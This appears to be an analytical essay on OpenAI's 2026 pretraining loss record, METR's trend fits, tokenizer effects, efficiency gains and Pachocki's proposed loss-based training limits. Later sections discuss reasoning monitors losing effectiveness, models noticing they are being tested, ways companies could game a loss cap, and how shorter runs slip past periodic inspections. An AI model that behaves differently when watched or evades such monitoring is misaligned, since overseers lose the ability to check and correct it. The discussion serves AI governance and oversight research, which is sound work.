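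Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, and a colleague fitted two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on the chart.

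The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The data include only 13 models, and the steep part of the trend covers less than a year.

### Faster research or a backlog

The fall may be steeper because research on pretraining has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Pachocki thinks a great many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that AI would contribute to those discoveries.

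gw offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. It then solved the problem and used both at once. The first result, in about March 2026, was Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Larger runs followed over the next five to six months. gw does not claim that this is certainly right but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

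The individual models fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began falling with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could already train a model with much lower loss in early 2025, but it then released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which had higher loss. A trend line through its releases in that period understates what its researchers could do and makes the later improvement look steeper.

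If the backlog explains most of the change, an average over a longer period is a better guide to the future. The fall from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026 averages about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's earlier rate but about a quarter of its later one. It should become clear in 2027 whether the faster rate will last, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

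Measurement problems could also have changed the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects they did, while Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely. OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small. Newer models also train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the record. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one uses fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the record would then understate the improvement between the two models.

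### Why capability did not jump as well

According to Techkoll, METR finds no break to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss, either in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration does not mean that models became useful seven times as fast.

Three METR researchers suggest a reason in a short note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for example to work through a problem before replying. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes, and both indices let models write at length. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from reasoning until late 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, with total capability rising fairly steadily.

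This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3. It implies that the recent fall in loss is poor evidence that competitors' products will improve several times as fast.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's interpretation, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

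That partly supports gw's account, since Anthropic, which did not have the same stall, shows a weaker break. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any acceleration at Anthropic. Most likely, progress did speed up modestly at both companies, and OpenAI's earlier stall makes the speed-up look much larger.

Nobody can tell from the two curves which company has the better pretrained models. The companies measured loss on different text, and some text is easier to predict. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

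Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model's tokenizer splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's splits it into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, and OpenAI researchers responded to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that such an adjustment is easy. The results still aren't comparable unless both companies test on the same sample of text.

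### Plans that go out of date

Better methods achieve more with the same training budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by combining the best public model recipe and the best public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about eight GPU-hours on an H100 at an MFU of 0.35, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

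If the two gains multiply, the same result needed 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019, an improvement of about 1.9 times a year. The runs were tiny and the recipes were public, so frontier companies may have gained more. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at 3 times a year. The table shows how a $100 million forecast for a model of a given capability changes if the developer starts later than planned and chip prices stay the same. The last row illustrates much faster progress.

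| Gain in efficiency per year | Cost after six months | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | $73 million | $53 million |
| 3 times | $58 million | $33 million |
| 10 times | $32 million | $10 million |

If progress continues at 3 times a year, a six-month-old forecast is further off than most errors in MFU would make it. The forecast of GPU-hours for a fixed model size and amount of text remains valid, because the arithmetic has not changed. But the claim that this run is needed to reach a certain capability, or that its result will be competitive, goes out of date. A developer can limit the problem by fixing the budget early and repeating its pilot runs shortly before training starts.

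A developer can often continue training an existing model on better data, but a new architecture usually requires starting again. Since most of the gains that Patel and Han measured came from data, retraining from scratch may delay progress less than one would expect from the length of a full run.

For the same reason, we can tell less about a model from its compute total as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, then two years from now a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. OpenAI's loss record doesn't solve this problem for outsiders, because it shows when each model appeared but not how much compute it used. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP instead. That would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

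### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the record partly to propose using loss as a shared measure of general intelligence. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki argues that this could work even if AI systems do most of the development, because surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction of text. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

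One such milestone is a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects those tools to work less well as loss approaches 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models to notice more often that someone is testing them. A developer would get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at METR's later rate, but would need nearly three years at the earlier rate. How soon a limit in that range would matter therefore depends on which trend holds.

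Loss is practical for this purpose because it is a single number that a developer can forecast from small runs. The developer can also measure it at any point in pretraining and stop before crossing the limit, whereas most capability tests need a more finished model.

Kaplan calls Pachocki's article valuable and wants to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The main drawback is that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better training methods for later.

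*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress such a limit would not affect. Ivanov collected 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the tokenizer-independent loss of their base models. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each model's ECI score from that loss and the release date.

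At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. That is 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Using web text instead of code made little difference, which also weakens the concern about OpenAI's test on code.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. If it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies under a cap would also move chips and researchers into reinforcement learning, so progress could continue at more than 52 per cent of the uncapped pace.

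Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, assess a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They consider it good, but weaker than other ways to slow development. Their main concerns are these:

- Companies could game the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler methods would be harder to detect.
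- Companies would accumulate better methods that they could not yet use. Someone could steal them, or a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.
- Today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Such systems could then probably help to build more capable models despite the cap.

They are less worried about comparing companies, since a third party could fairly easily prepare a common test sample. They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could add further limits later. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

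A company that broke the agreement would need time to train a new model, but the efficiency improvements it had accumulated would shorten that time. If methods became three times as efficient over a year, the company could match the capped model in about 30 days instead of 90. It could also train for the full 90 days and produce a model with three times the effective compute.

### Less time for inspection

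Shorter runs also leave outsiders less time to notice what a developer is training. The students who tested Epoch AI's model of run length in 2023 gave the example of periodic inspections of data centres. If an inspector visits every 90 days and the developer does not plan around the visits, a 90-day run will always coincide with a visit, a 20-day run will do so 22 per cent of the time, and a 14-hour run less than 1 per cent of the time.

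Longer runs also give researchers more calendar time to examine the model during training, for instance by studying its internal workings or testing whether it misbehaves in situations staged to encourage that. A developer can gain that time in a short run by pausing it, as OpenAI paused training in September 2026, but this doesn't help an outside inspector who learns of the run only after it has finished. Inspectors could rely less on visits by requiring notice before a run starts, or by checking continuous records of how the chips were used. Without such measures, inspectors are less likely to see a run in progress when a developer uses better methods to shorten its runs.
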